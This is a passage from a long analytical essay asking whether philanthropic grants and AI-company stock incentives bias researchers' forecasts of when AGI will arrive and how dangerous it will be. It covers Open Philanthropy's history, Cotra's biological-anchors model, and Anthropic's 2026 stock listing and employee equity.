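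This is good evidence that Amodei didn't invent the danger to sell Anthropic's models, and Brockman's reaction suggests that talking about safety wasn't an obvious way to raise money in 2017. It is much weaker evidence that fundraising didn't influence Amodei's predicted dates. Someone could worry about superintelligence in 2013 without expecting it soon, and Amodei was running a company that needed investors when he said that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

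Alexander's examples of people who left AI companies are also a better reply to Lennard than to Sacks. Christiano and Kokotajlo both quit OpenAI and started nonprofits. Groups like theirs usually depend on the kind of donors Weiss-Blatt lists, and Kokotajlo's has taken money from Tallinn's fund. The survey of academics is a better reply to Sacks, because most AI academics don't rely on safety grants.

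### Early dates and danger are separate claims

In the autumn, both sides often treated a warning about danger as if it were a forecast of when AGI will arrive. A person can warn that AGI is dangerous without claiming it is near, or claim it is near without warning of danger, and different people gain from each combination.

| Claim | Who could gain from it | Someone who has made it |
|---|---|---|
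| AGI is near and will be very useful | AI companies looking for investors | Altman, who said in early 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build it |
| AGI is near and could kill everyone | Safety groups with projects that produce results quickly | Coxon |
| AGI is decades away and could kill everyone | Safety groups with slower projects, and universities | The median AI researcher in 2023 |
| AGI is speculative and present harms matter more | Groups that work on present harms, and AI companies that want to avoid limits on advanced models | Müller and Spielkamp |

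A donor who agreed with the median researcher of 2023 would expect AGI to be decades away, but would still have good reason to fund safety research. Sacks and Weiss-Blatt mostly offer evidence that donors pay for warnings about danger, which is therefore not evidence that donors pay for predictions that AGI is near.

### Does the money follow early dates?

Funding probably does reward AI companies to some extent for claiming that AGI is near. Investors who expect a company to build AGI in three years should pay more for its shares than investors who expect it in thirty. Predictions of extinction are less obviously good for business, since they encourage regulation. The fall in AI stocks during the September warnings is consistent with this, though share prices move for many reasons over a few days.

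Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder, also spends more when it expects AGI sooner, and it gave shorter timelines as one of its reasons for speeding up in 2026. This brings more money to the whole field, but it doesn't necessarily reward the researcher who predicts an early date. If she persuades a donor to raise the chance of AGI within five years from 20% to 40%, every project that would produce results in that time becomes twice as valuable to the donor, including her competitors' projects. She gets only a small share of the extra money, but all the damage to her reputation if she is wrong.

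An applicant would have a stronger personal reason to name an early date if a funder who expected AGI soon took agreement about timelines as a sign of good judgment. A funder could test for this by comparing the forecasts of applicants it accepted with those of similar applicants it rejected. No such comparison appears to be public. Some critics think Open Philanthropy did the opposite and preferred people with long timelines.

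### Does it change what people believe?

Leaders in AI safety expect AGI earlier than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, 59 people surveyed at a summit for leaders and thinkers on existential risk gave a median date of 2033 for AGI and a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. In 2023, the median answers from AI researchers were 2047 and 5%. The surveys used different definitions and took place more than two years apart, but the gap is large.

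Salaries and grants could have caused some of this gap, but who chooses to join the field could explain a lot of it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of the audience at a public event at Harvard, taken before the event began, that used a slightly changed version of the 2023 extinction question. The mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean, and the median was in the 40–60% range. Some of the difference probably came from the new wording, the multiple-choice answers and two years of AI progress, but people who attend out of interest, without being paid, can clearly be far more worried than AI researchers.

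The Harvard question was about danger, so it can't show that selection applies equally to beliefs about when AGI will arrive. The histories of Amodei and Coxon suggest that some people choose AI jobs because they already fear AI, but they don't show whether those people come to expect AGI sooner once they have the job.

### Are the early dates exaggerated?

If funding had led people to exaggerate how fast AI would improve, most recent forecasts should have predicted too much progress. Todd scored recent forecasts and found that most groups had underestimated progress, which is evidence against this. Someone could still be right about the next year or two and expect AGI far too early.

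In 2019 Alexander suggested surveying researchers about what they feel uncomfortable saying, which would test the charge more directly. If Taylor was right, people with safety grants should give later dates in anonymous answers than in their published work. If Coxon is right, staff at AI companies should admit to more fear anonymously than they express in public. The survey would need separate questions about dates and danger, because a researcher might overstate how soon AGI will come and still understate how much it frightens her.

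## Have the largest funders favoured long timelines instead?

Taylor thought money pushed people towards early dates for AGI, but Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the field's largest funder pushed them towards later ones. In December 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), he asked people who knew Open Philanthropy from the inside to correct his account of its history. He believed that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists at Oxford had expected AGI too late and had underestimated the chance that it would kill everyone. He also believed that these views had determined how the money was spent, and that the funder had promoted them at the expense of better ones.

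He wanted evidence that someone who expected AGI within 30 years, or put the risk of ruin above 10%, had controlled large grants before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He would also accept evidence that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. It didn't count if staff had argued about timelines or invited dissenters to give talks.

Yudkowsky was partly describing his own attempts to raise money for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that two of its reports represented its view, and that MIRI should address their premises if it wanted a grant. One was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI. The other, by Joe Carlsmith, put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%.

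Yudkowsky thinks some of the researchers who did get grants were selected for their views, and others knew "implicitly where their bread is buttered". He has no estimate of how much each factor contributed. He thinks the funder's staff sincerely tried to get the answer right, but didn't realize how hard it is to keep beliefs free of "what plays well with our funders and friends".

### How Cotra got to 2050

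Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020. She based this estimate on six comparisons with biology, called anchors, and gave each some weight. She then estimated how fast better methods would reduce the computation needed, and when someone would be able and willing to pay for it.

| Anchor | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Time for better methods to halve this | Lowest it could eventually fall |
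|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain's learning over a lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 10^26 |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10^31 | 3 years | 3 × 10^29 |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 3 × 10^30 |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 3 × 10^31 |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 2 years | 10^34 |
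| All animal brains over the course of evolution | 10^41 | 2 years | 10^36 |

The highest anchor is ten trillion times the lowest, so the forecast depends heavily on the weight given to each anchor. Better methods alone would take between 7 and 12 years to make up a tenfold difference, though cheaper chips and bigger budgets would shorten that. Cotra's median was about 2050. Kokotajlo changed each input in her spreadsheet to the value he thought most plausible and got a median of about 2030.

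Yudkowsky asked why people who can get either date from the same model don't admit that their intuition comes first. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, although they still played a central role. In Cotra (2021), *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, he had told Cotra that her report was by far the best thing on the subject. Cotra agreed there that the difference between 2050 and 2032 would affect Open Philanthropy's priorities, and said the organization was working on projects that could persuade it of much shorter timelines.

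The deeper dispute is about whether the anchors are relevant at all. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that they aren't, because engineers don't build minds the way evolution did. Defenders point to other cases in which human inventions differ in efficiency from their natural counterparts by a fairly predictable amount. The support for this was an eight-page document, and even a defender of the report called the argument "kind of crazy" in an absolute sense, though he thought every other method was worse.

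The report also set a very high bar for transformative AI. It would have to speed up economic growth tenfold, to 20–30% a year, if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Matthew Barnett, who still expects transformative AI in about 2045, objects that Yudkowsky treats the report as a forecast of AGI, which could come years earlier.

Karnofsky, who oversaw the funder's AI work, was less attached to the date than Yudkowsky suggests. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky (2021) agreed that the model ignored important factors, such as how hard it is to collect training data, but he used it to decide which forecasts were reasonable. His probabilities for transformative AI were at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100.

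Two details of that essay support Yudkowsky. Karnofsky wrote that he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060, which on most subjects would mean a 60–65% chance. He lowered this to 50% because he thought such a claim carried a burden of proof. He also wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50%, so a researcher with a 2030 median could read that the person in charge of AI grants found her view hard to understand. Karnofsky now thinks Kokotajlo, who objected at the time, was closer to the truth.

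But Karnofsky was also trying to persuade people who expected transformative AI much later or never, most of whom found 2050 startlingly early. In an email published on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), he compared the arguments among insiders to those among climate scientists. He wrote that outsiders may find the details bewildering, but that this is no reason to dismiss the ways in which the experts differ from conventional wisdom.

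### Which scenarios the grants were for

Buck Shlegeris was one of several people who answered Yudkowsky in the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He runs Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that Open Philanthropy has funded. Shlegeris wrote that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky's cut-offs. Staff thought they could achieve more in those scenarios, which is the argument from leverage. He cited a 2016 essay in which Karnofsky said he wouldn't have given AI such a high priority if he had thought the chance of AGI within 20 years was less than 10%.

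This is a good reply to the claim that a 2050 median controlled the grants, but Shlegeris's 30-year cut-off is easy to meet. A funder with a 30-year median gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, so it would be justified in spending most of its money on those early scenarios if grants had even slightly more effect in them. It would be more informative to know how much money went to work that assumed AGI within ten years.

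In his own reply, Karnofsky wrote that between 2016 and 2022 he spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He gave no amounts. He also doubts that Open Philanthropy would have done better by acting more like the people with the shortest timelines, because many of them wanted more alignment research and less policy work, or wanted it to give away as much as it could.

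In the LessWrong discussion, a researcher, apparently Rohin Shah, conceded part of Yudkowsky's case. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) introduces Shah as a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which had Open Philanthropy funding. He agreed that a median timeline of about 30 years and a 10% risk of ruin fairly summarized what Open Philanthropy believed around 2020, but he didn't think these beliefs had much effect on its grants for technical research. He remembered being frustrated when an Open Philanthropy employee refused to tell him their view on something because they didn't want grantees to adopt it. He acknowledged that some people did defer to the funder, but thought this was more because of its reputation for good thinking than because of its money.

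Refusing to answer one grantee's question offers little protection when the funder also publishes long reports on the subject. Cotton-Barratt, who had disagreed with parts of these reports, accepted that their authors' jobs at a major funder complicated matters. But he thought it was far more important that someone had published an argument detailed enough for others to criticize.

Others described a different reason for keeping short timelines quiet. One person recalled a private talk in 2018 by two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it. The speakers took short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential, because they feared others would conclude that AI was worth building but not that it was dangerous. If such secrecy was common, the field's published AGI forecasts were later than its private ones, but fear of speeding up AI would explain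 the difference at least as well as money.

Tom Davidson's work is a partial test of whether Open Philanthropy suppressed early dates for AGI. Davidson, who also worked there, extended Cotra's approach to include AI speeding up AI research before it became transformative, and got considerably shorter timelines. Open Philanthropy published his report in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. An engineer on the project says the basic model existed by December 2021 and the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy's reports usually took over a year and went through a slow outside review, so there is no need to suppose that it held this one back until early dates were respectable. The report doesn't quite meet Yudkowsky's test, because the public couldn't read it before ChatGPT, but it is good evidence that staff could work on shorter timelines and publish them.

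Yudkowsky wasn't satisfied by this. He compared Open Philanthropy to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship, who tells passengers heading for the lifeboats that there is a 10% chance of sinking within a week. He argued that funding work on early AGI may do little good if the funder also tells researchers that AGI probably won't arrive early, because they then write papers instead of treating it as an emergency. His argument is about the quality of the research, so counting grants by timeline can't settle it.

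Yudkowsky's charge is weakest on Oxford. In 2017, Ord asked eight well-known staff at the Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so only two of the eight were 30 or more years away. MacAskill says his own timelines were wrong at the time, but that nobody should treat him as typical of Oxford. Ord published these numbers only after Yudkowsky made his charge, so an outsider in 2020 had little way of knowing that Cotra's date was later than most of the Oxford medians.

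### Outside forecasters expected even less

If pressure to please Open Philanthropy had shaped forecasts, people who wanted its money should have ended up with views close to its own. Yudkowsky's example was a group of superforecasters who, he said, gave AI a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did win gold by then. Someone who checked the tournament he seemed to mean found that the superforecasters had given at least 5%.

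The superforecasters did expect much slower progress than Open Philanthropy. In her 2020 report for the funder, Cotra predicted that a company would spend $1 billion training a single model in 2025. In 2022, the superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run would cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Cotra's figure for 2025 was more than three times theirs for 2050. GPT-4, released in early 2023, probably cost about $60 million to train.

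Open Philanthropy had not hired the forecasters either. It gave no money specifically for the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, according to *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023). It recommended $6.3 million in grants to the organizers that December, so the organizers may have hoped for its support, but the individual forecasters had little to gain from this.

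Yudkowsky replied that the forecasters might have sensed the funder wanted to hear that AGI was even further away and less dangerous than the funder itself thought. One critic answered that a funder might equally want forecasters to be more extreme than itself, so that its own views looked moderate. A theory of hidden pressure that fits either result is hard to test. Yudkowsky accepted that the superforecasters may have been honest and wrong.

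Other forecasts support the same conclusion. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, used its money to commission predictions of AI progress, which turned out to be large underestimates. The pace of progress also surprised some very good forecasters he consulted who specialized in AI. His later review, *AI forecasting two years in*, compares predictions for two benchmarks in 2024 and finds that superforecasters and AI experts both expected lower scores than Metaculus users did. Open Philanthropy also published an analysis finding that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. It would have had little reason to publish this if it wanted to defend long timelines.

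### Who won the worldview prizes

The easiest of Yudkowsky's claims to check is that the AI Worldviews Contest predictably gave all the money to essays arguing for longer timelines or lower risk. Open Philanthropy launched the contest in March 2023 to find arguments that might change its mind about timelines or risk. There were 135 entries and six winners.

| Winning essay | Main argument | Prize |
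|---|---|---|
| *AGI and the EMH*, by Halperin, Mazlish and Chow | Interest rates suggest that markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years | $50,000 |
| *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, by Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no reason to expect AI's abilities to leap suddenly out of control | $50,000 |
| *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, by David Wheaton | Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce an AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals | $37,500 |
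| *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable events in the past give a starting estimate of the risk | $37,500 |
| *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, by Michael Cohen | An AI that learns to imitate people probably won't cause extinction | $25,000 |
| *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, by Alex Bates | Allowing for uncertainty at every step makes a low risk more likely than the usual estimates suggest | $25,000 |

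The claim holds up well. No winner argued for earlier AGI, and at least five of the six argued for a later date or lower risk. Freitas-Groff's essay is harder to classify, but risk estimates that start from past events tend to be lower than those that start from detailed stories of AI takeover. Open Philanthropy separately gave $75,000 to the organizers of the superforecasters' tournament. Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's AI worldview.

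However, only the essay on interest rates, which won $50,000 of the $225,000 in prizes, was mainly about when AGI will arrive. The other winning essays were about how dangerous AI will be. The contest is therefore much better evidence that arguments for lower risk impressed the judges than that the judges wanted to hear that AGI will arrive later.

It is also unclear how surprising the result was, because nobody seems to have published how many entries argued each side. If the judges had ignored the conclusions, all six prizes would have gone to the reassuring side once in 64 contests if half the entries were on that side, and about once in four if four fifths were. A funder that already worried about AI would also naturally receive more arguments that it worried too much, and perhaps learn more from them. The judges said they disagreed with some of the winners' conclusions and warned researchers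 not to treat the winners as a guide to what Open Philanthropy would fund, though an applicant looking for hints might still have done so.

The FTX Future Fund had tried a different design in 2022, offering prizes for arguments that moved its probabilities far enough in either direction. Entrants therefore knew in advance that a persuasive case for early AGI could win. FTX collapsed before the fund could award the main prizes. One participant in the discussion with Yudkowsky believes Open Philanthropy ran its contest only because FTX had started one and then failed, and that Open Philanthropy wasn't excited by the entries it got.

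The contest also falls outside the period Yudkowsky wanted to discuss, since Open Philanthropy announced the winners in September 2023. He said that only opinions from before ChatGPT counted, because ChatGPT changed what people could say without embarrassment.

### The gap between funders and researchers

In 2023, someone discussing Davidson's report complained that Open Philanthropy and the average funder had timelines two to three times as long as the median safety researcher's. If a funder's median was still 2050, the typical researcher's would have been between 2032 and 2037. Cotra had already shortened her timeline considerably by then, so the gap between her and the researchers was probably smaller.

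The writer based his complaint on an impression of how much computation researchers thought AGI would need. He guessed that most would say between 10^29 and 10^33 operations, well below Davidson's default. He suspected that funders dismissed the disagreement as the result of who chooses to work on AI safety. He wanted Open Philanthropy to investigate the disagreement and spend at least part of its budget as if the researchers were right.

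Another participant agreed that selection effects bias the safety community towards short timelines, but thought that stronger biases, such as the wish to sound sober, push everyone else towards long ones. He preferred to argue about AGI directly rather than guess which bias was larger.

The size of the gap was a guess, but if the gap was real, it counts against one part of Yudkowsky's charge. Researchers who had learned to say what the funder wanted should have been naming dates close to 2050, so either they weren't under much pressure or they resisted it. Open Philanthropy also can't have been selecting strictly for late dates if many of the people it paid expected AGI much sooner than it did. Researchers could still have conformed in their papers or grant applications, since the writer described what they believed and didn't compare it with what they wrote.

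### Which way the money pushed

Before 2023, Open Philanthropy's money favored early AGI dates compared with opinion outside AI safety, but late dates compared with the views of many researchers in the field. It paid people to prepare for AGI within a few decades, when most of the world gave the subject no thought and superforecasters expected slow progress. Its grants gave academics outside the field a reason to take earlier dates seriously. But its best-known forecast was later than those of many AI safety researchers, and its head of AI work had publicly called a better-than-even chance by 2036 hard to sympathize with. Someone who expected AGI in 2030 therefore had some reason to describe that date to the funder as a possibility worth preparing for, instead of as the likely outcome.

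That is a much stronger reason to present a belief cautiously than to give it up. Applicants didn't have to share Open Philanthropy's median AGI date to get money for work on scenarios where AGI arrives early, because the funder wanted to prepare for those too. MIRI is the clearest case of a group that might have gained by changing its views, but it also disagreed with Open Philanthropy about how likely AI was to kill everyone and which research would help. Nobody has shown that it lost funding because of its timelines in particular.

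Since 2023, any reward for predicting a late date for AGI has probably shrunk and may have reversed. An applicant who wanted to please Coefficient Giving today would have little reason to say 2050 and might be tempted to say 2030. Karnofsky, who no longer runs its AI work, now puts the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%. Coefficient Giving gives shorter timelines as one of its reasons for spending faster. Yudkowsky himself thinks people now lose credibility for a median estimate more than 30 years away.

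## Do shares in AI companies give researchers a stake in near-term AGI?

Safety researchers at AI companies get their income from their employers, not from Coefficient Giving. Part of their pay is in shares, some of which have become extremely valuable. On November 19, 2026, Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq at $83 a share, valuing it at about $1.5 trillion. If AI shares are worth more when AGI is close, the people who own them have a financial reason to expect it soon, and perhaps to tell others that it is coming.

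### How staff get shares, and when they can sell

A new employee usually receives a grant of stock options, which let her buy shares later at a fixed price, or restricted stock units, which turn into shares without any payment. The grant vests, or becomes hers, in stages, often over about four years, and if she leaves she loses whatever hasn't vested. At Anthropic nothing vests in the first six months, according to *Scoop* (Mills 2026), an Axios interview with Jacob Coxon the day after he resigned.

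While a company is private, staff can generally sell shares only in sales that it approves. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reported that some Anthropic employees sold part of their holdings to investors before the listing. OpenAI is still private, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects it to list next year. In October 2025, its current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. The Wall Street Journal later put OpenAI's average stock pay for that year at about $1.5 million per employee. Investors had raised the valuation to $852 billion by June 2026, although Fortune (2026) mentioned talk that private buyers had become less keen on the shares. OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so outsiders know less about what its staff hold.

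Anthropic's staff can now sell their shares on the open market, but only gradually. The table combines the lock-up terms given by Fore (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* and by MarketWatch (2026) in *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*.

| When | What holders may sell |
|---|---|
| First trading day | 10% of the stock held by employees other than the founders. With directors, former staff and consultants, this came to 315 million shares |
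| December 15 and January 5 | 303 million shares on each date, including some that belong to business partners |
| January 19 and February 2 | 353 million shares on each date, also including partners' shares |
| After the company reports its 2026 results | Another 35% of employees' stock, out of 1.7 billion shares across all holders |
| Over the following months | The rest, in stages |

An employee who wanted to sell all her shares on the first day therefore had to keep at least 90% of them. For most of the next year, her wealth will depend on what other people will pay for Anthropic shares.

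### What the holdings are worth

Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that Anthropic's filings list about 1.8 billion staff options and over 1.1 billion other awards. The options let employees buy shares at an average of $2.91. At $83 a share, each option is worth about $80, and the options and awards together are worth roughly $235 billion. Fore puts the total at $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees.

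Most employees have much less than that. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 of them hold more than $10 million, which would put the median near $10 million. The same estimate puts 600 early employees above $100 million, while Fore cites a count of at least 400. The totals probably include unvested awards, so employees will get some of this money only if they stay.

The shares have also lost value. They closed at $97.17 on the first day and $88.30 on the second. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* that they were below the $83 offer price by the following Tuesday and lost another 8% on Wednesday. Within a week, a holding worth $10 million at the offer price was worth less than $9.2 million.

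Nobody has published a breakdown of shareholdings by type of job, so there is only one clear figure for a safety researcher. Chris Olah, a co-founder who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, had about 243 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). At $83 each, they were worth about $20 billion. His holding is a poor guide to what an alignment researcher who joined in 2024 would have. Anthropic doesn't negotiate pay offers, so that researcher may well hold about as much as an engineer hired at the same level in the same month, but that is a guess.

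Even a typical holding is large compared with a salary. Anthropic has advertised base pay of $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineers, as Fore noted in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. A $10 million holding equals 12 to 29 years of that pay.

### A reason to hope and a reason to persuade

An employee who owns shares in an AI company can profit from AGI arriving soon or from investors believing that it will. If she keeps her shares until AGI arrives, and her company earns a large part of the profits, she gains from AGI itself. This gives her a reason to hope that AGI is near, which can lead to motivated reasoning. If she sells earlier, her profit depends on what investors believe when she sells. This gives her a reason to report selectively to convince them that AGI is near, whether or not it is.

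An ordinary researcher has little financial reason to persuade others that AGI is near. Suppose her widely read forecast raises Anthropic's value by 0.01%, or $150 million. Her $10 million holding would gain $1,000, and she would risk her reputation if the forecast were wrong. A co-founder with $20 billion would gain $2 million from the same forecast, and investors pay far more attention to what co-founders say. If shares lead anyone to exaggerate in public, it is most likely company leaders and the people who write their announcements.

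People can hope without having any influence over investors, so a junior researcher can do it as easily as the chief executive. In the lawsuit experiments, students leaned towards their own side when only a few dollars were at stake. A stake of ten million dollars might not produce a proportionally larger bias, but there is little reason to think it produces none.

### An illustration with $10 million

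Suppose an employee holds $10 million of shares in an AI company and can sell all of them either at the end of 2027, when the lock-up should be over, or at the end of 2031. The prices below are invented and assume that her company is among those that build AGI and that money is still useful afterwards.

| When AGI arrives | Sold in 2027, if investors then expect AGI soon | Sold in 2027, if investors then think it is far off | Sold in 2031 |
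|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $13 million | $8 million | $40 million |
| 2036 | $13 million | $8 million | $15 million |
| 2050 | $13 million | $8 million | $6 million |

If she sells in 2027, the true date of AGI doesn't affect how much she gets, because AGI hasn't arrived by then in any of the three cases. She gets $5 million more if investors are optimistic. If she waits until 2031, the amount depends heavily on the true date and no longer on what investors believe today.

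Suppose she plans to wait and gives the three dates probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. Her shares then have an expected value of $19.8 million. If she moves ten percentage points of probability from 2050 to 2029, the expected value rises by $3.4 million. Reading a persuasive essay for or against short timelines can therefore make her feel millions of dollars richer or poorer.

But she also has to decide when to sell, and a mistaken forecast could cost her money. If she waits because she expects AGI in 2029 and it comes in 2050, she ends up with $6 million instead of the $8–13 million she could have had in 2027. A philanthropic grant carries no such penalty for a wrong forecast. Shares give her reasons both to want AGI soon and to get the date right, and it isn't obvious which affects her beliefs more.

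Fear of catastrophe makes early AGI much less attractive. If AGI in 2029 has a 25% chance of killing everyone, the expected value of waiting falls from $40 million to $30 million. A 62.5% chance lowers it to $15 million, the same as for AGI in 2036 with no such danger. According to Alexander, Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, which would cut the $40 million to $8 million. These figures count only the money, but a catastrophe would also kill her and everyone she knows, so a much smaller risk could be enough to make her hope that AGI comes late.

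An employee who fears early catastrophe should also prefer to sell in 2027, while she can still spend or give away the money. The price she gets would then depend on what investors believe, and it would be highest if they expected AGI soon but didn't share her fears. If she warns the public about extinction, she is probably acting against her financial interest.

### Does the share price depend on AGI?

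The illustration assumes that AI shares rise when AGI looks closer, but their price may depend more on sales of AI that falls short of AGI. If AGI doesn't arrive until 2050 but the company's products sell extremely well, her shares might be worth $30 million in 2031, twice what the table gives for AGI in 2036. If a rival builds AGI in 2029, her shares might be worth almost nothing. An Anthropic shareholder should want Anthropic to do well, and early AGI is only one way that could happen.

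Anthropic's share price has roughly followed its sales so far. The $83 listing price was 41% above the equivalent of $58.90 a share that investors paid in the private round of May and June. Annualized revenue rose about 38% between May and September, from $47 billion to $65 billion. The match is only suggestive, because AI forecasters were also moving their predicted dates for AGI earlier during those months, and the private investors bought a class of share with extra rights.

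Slower sales growth can quickly lower an AI company's value. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% in three months, but this was considered disappointing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) estimated from prediction markets that the news lowered the company's value by about 4%, and thought the drop would have been larger if people hadn't already known that its models were doing poorly.

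A clear sign of rapid AI progress didn't obviously make Anthropic's shareholders richer in the short term. On November 20, the day after the listing, Anthropic announced that its AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The shares fell by 9% that day and were below the offer price by Tuesday. The proof probably didn't cause the fall. Tangermann points to high inflation, new tariffs, the scandal at Nvidia and the prospect of a Congress less friendly to data centers, while MarketWatch blames the number of shares coming onto the market.

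But current sales can't justify the price on their own. At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic was worth 23 times its annualized revenue, and it had only recently begun to make an operating profit. Gerry Tsoukalas, an Oxford business professor quoted by Cameron, says the company has to grow into a valuation "that assumes it wins at absolutely everything." In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. Investors who believe in that plan are betting on something close to AGI, even if they think of it as revenue growth.

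### Do warnings of doom help the price?

Alexander writes that warning of catastrophe to push up share prices, as some critics believe AI companies do, would be an "incredibly dumb" plot. Anthropic's prospectus supports him. Mowshowitz found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary technical ones. He thinks that, to look like a normal company, Anthropic played down both the danger and how much it would sacrifice for safety. If Anthropic thought fear of extinction attracted investors, it would have given the risk more space in a document written for them.

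But Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown on September 12, about two months before the listing. That wasn't an obvious way to raise the share price, but it may not have cost the company much either. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) take the danger of AI seriously but suspect that AI bosses may be trying to fool the public. It is hard to infer a company's motive from its public warnings when it describes the danger more mildly to investors.

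### Kokotajlo's $2 million

Giving up shares to speak freely is better evidence of sincerity than talking about one's motives. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement not to criticize it. According to Alexander, refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Much of this had already vested, so he was risking pay he had earned.

Kokotajlo refused and kept his equity. Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024. Altman then said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so, and the company released most former staff from their promises not to criticize it. Kokotajlo didn't know that OpenAI would back down when he refused, so the outcome doesn't make his refusal less sincere.

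The refusal shows that he cared more about being able to criticize OpenAI than about $2 million. It is less direct evidence about his timeline, since the agreement restricted criticism and he could have signed it and kept predicting early AGI. But it fits what he said he believed. Someone who thinks AGI will probably arrive within a few years and then kill everyone expects to get little use out of $2 million, so he would see giving it up as a smaller sacrifice than a colleague with long timelines would.

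If owning shares in OpenAI had pushed his dates earlier, they should have moved later once he left. Before he worked there, his version of Cotra's model gave a median of about 2030. In November 2023, while working at OpenAI, he said in a public discussion with Cotra and Ege Erdil that he expected AI to be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs by about 2027. By early 2026, almost two years after he left, his median was 2030. His dates moved earlier again as AI research sped up during 2026.

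The move from 2027 to 2030 fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. The 2030 forecast was for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a harder test than doing remote jobs. He also kept his shares when he left, so unless he sold them soon afterwards, his financial stake didn't end with the job. And he later shifted back towards early dates when he had no OpenAI salary or promotion to think about.

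### What Coxon gave up

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. Alexander says Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars.

The size of this sacrifice depends on what he would otherwise have done. Suppose, using invented numbers, that his grant was worth $10 million and vested evenly over four years. By resigning he gave up all $10 million, but he would have had to work nearly four more years to earn it. If he had waited two months, he could have left with an eighth of it, or $1.25 million. The $1.25 million is the better measure of what he gave up to speak when he did. That is still a lot of money to forgo rather than wait two months, and it is strong evidence that he wasn't trying to profit from Anthropic's listing.

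He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Those shares might rise in value if his warning convinced investors that AGI was close. But he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, and someone trying to raise OpenAI's share price would have chosen a different message.

Coxon doesn't seem to have published a timeline before he left, so nobody can check whether it changed afterwards. His warning about the end of the decade described what other people at AI companies believe. Alexander quotes estimates from two other well-known people who left AI companies, Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, but these are about how likely catastrophe is, not when AGI will arrive.

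Researchers who give up millions of dollars by leaving are also unusual, since they are almost by definition the people money influences least. Their choices show that shares don't control what every researcher believes or says, but are weak evidence about colleagues who stay. Mills adds that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked at their companies for years, and had presumably already received their stock.

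Some people who stayed were just as blunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Other colleagues called Coxon's posts "broadly accurate", according to paddo's personal blog (2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). They wrote this about two months before the listing, when investors' opinions mattered most to their wealth. This counts against the idea that staff with shares won't say anything that might frighten investors, though it may have taken less courage than it seems, because Amodei himself said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

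### What the companies do about the conflict

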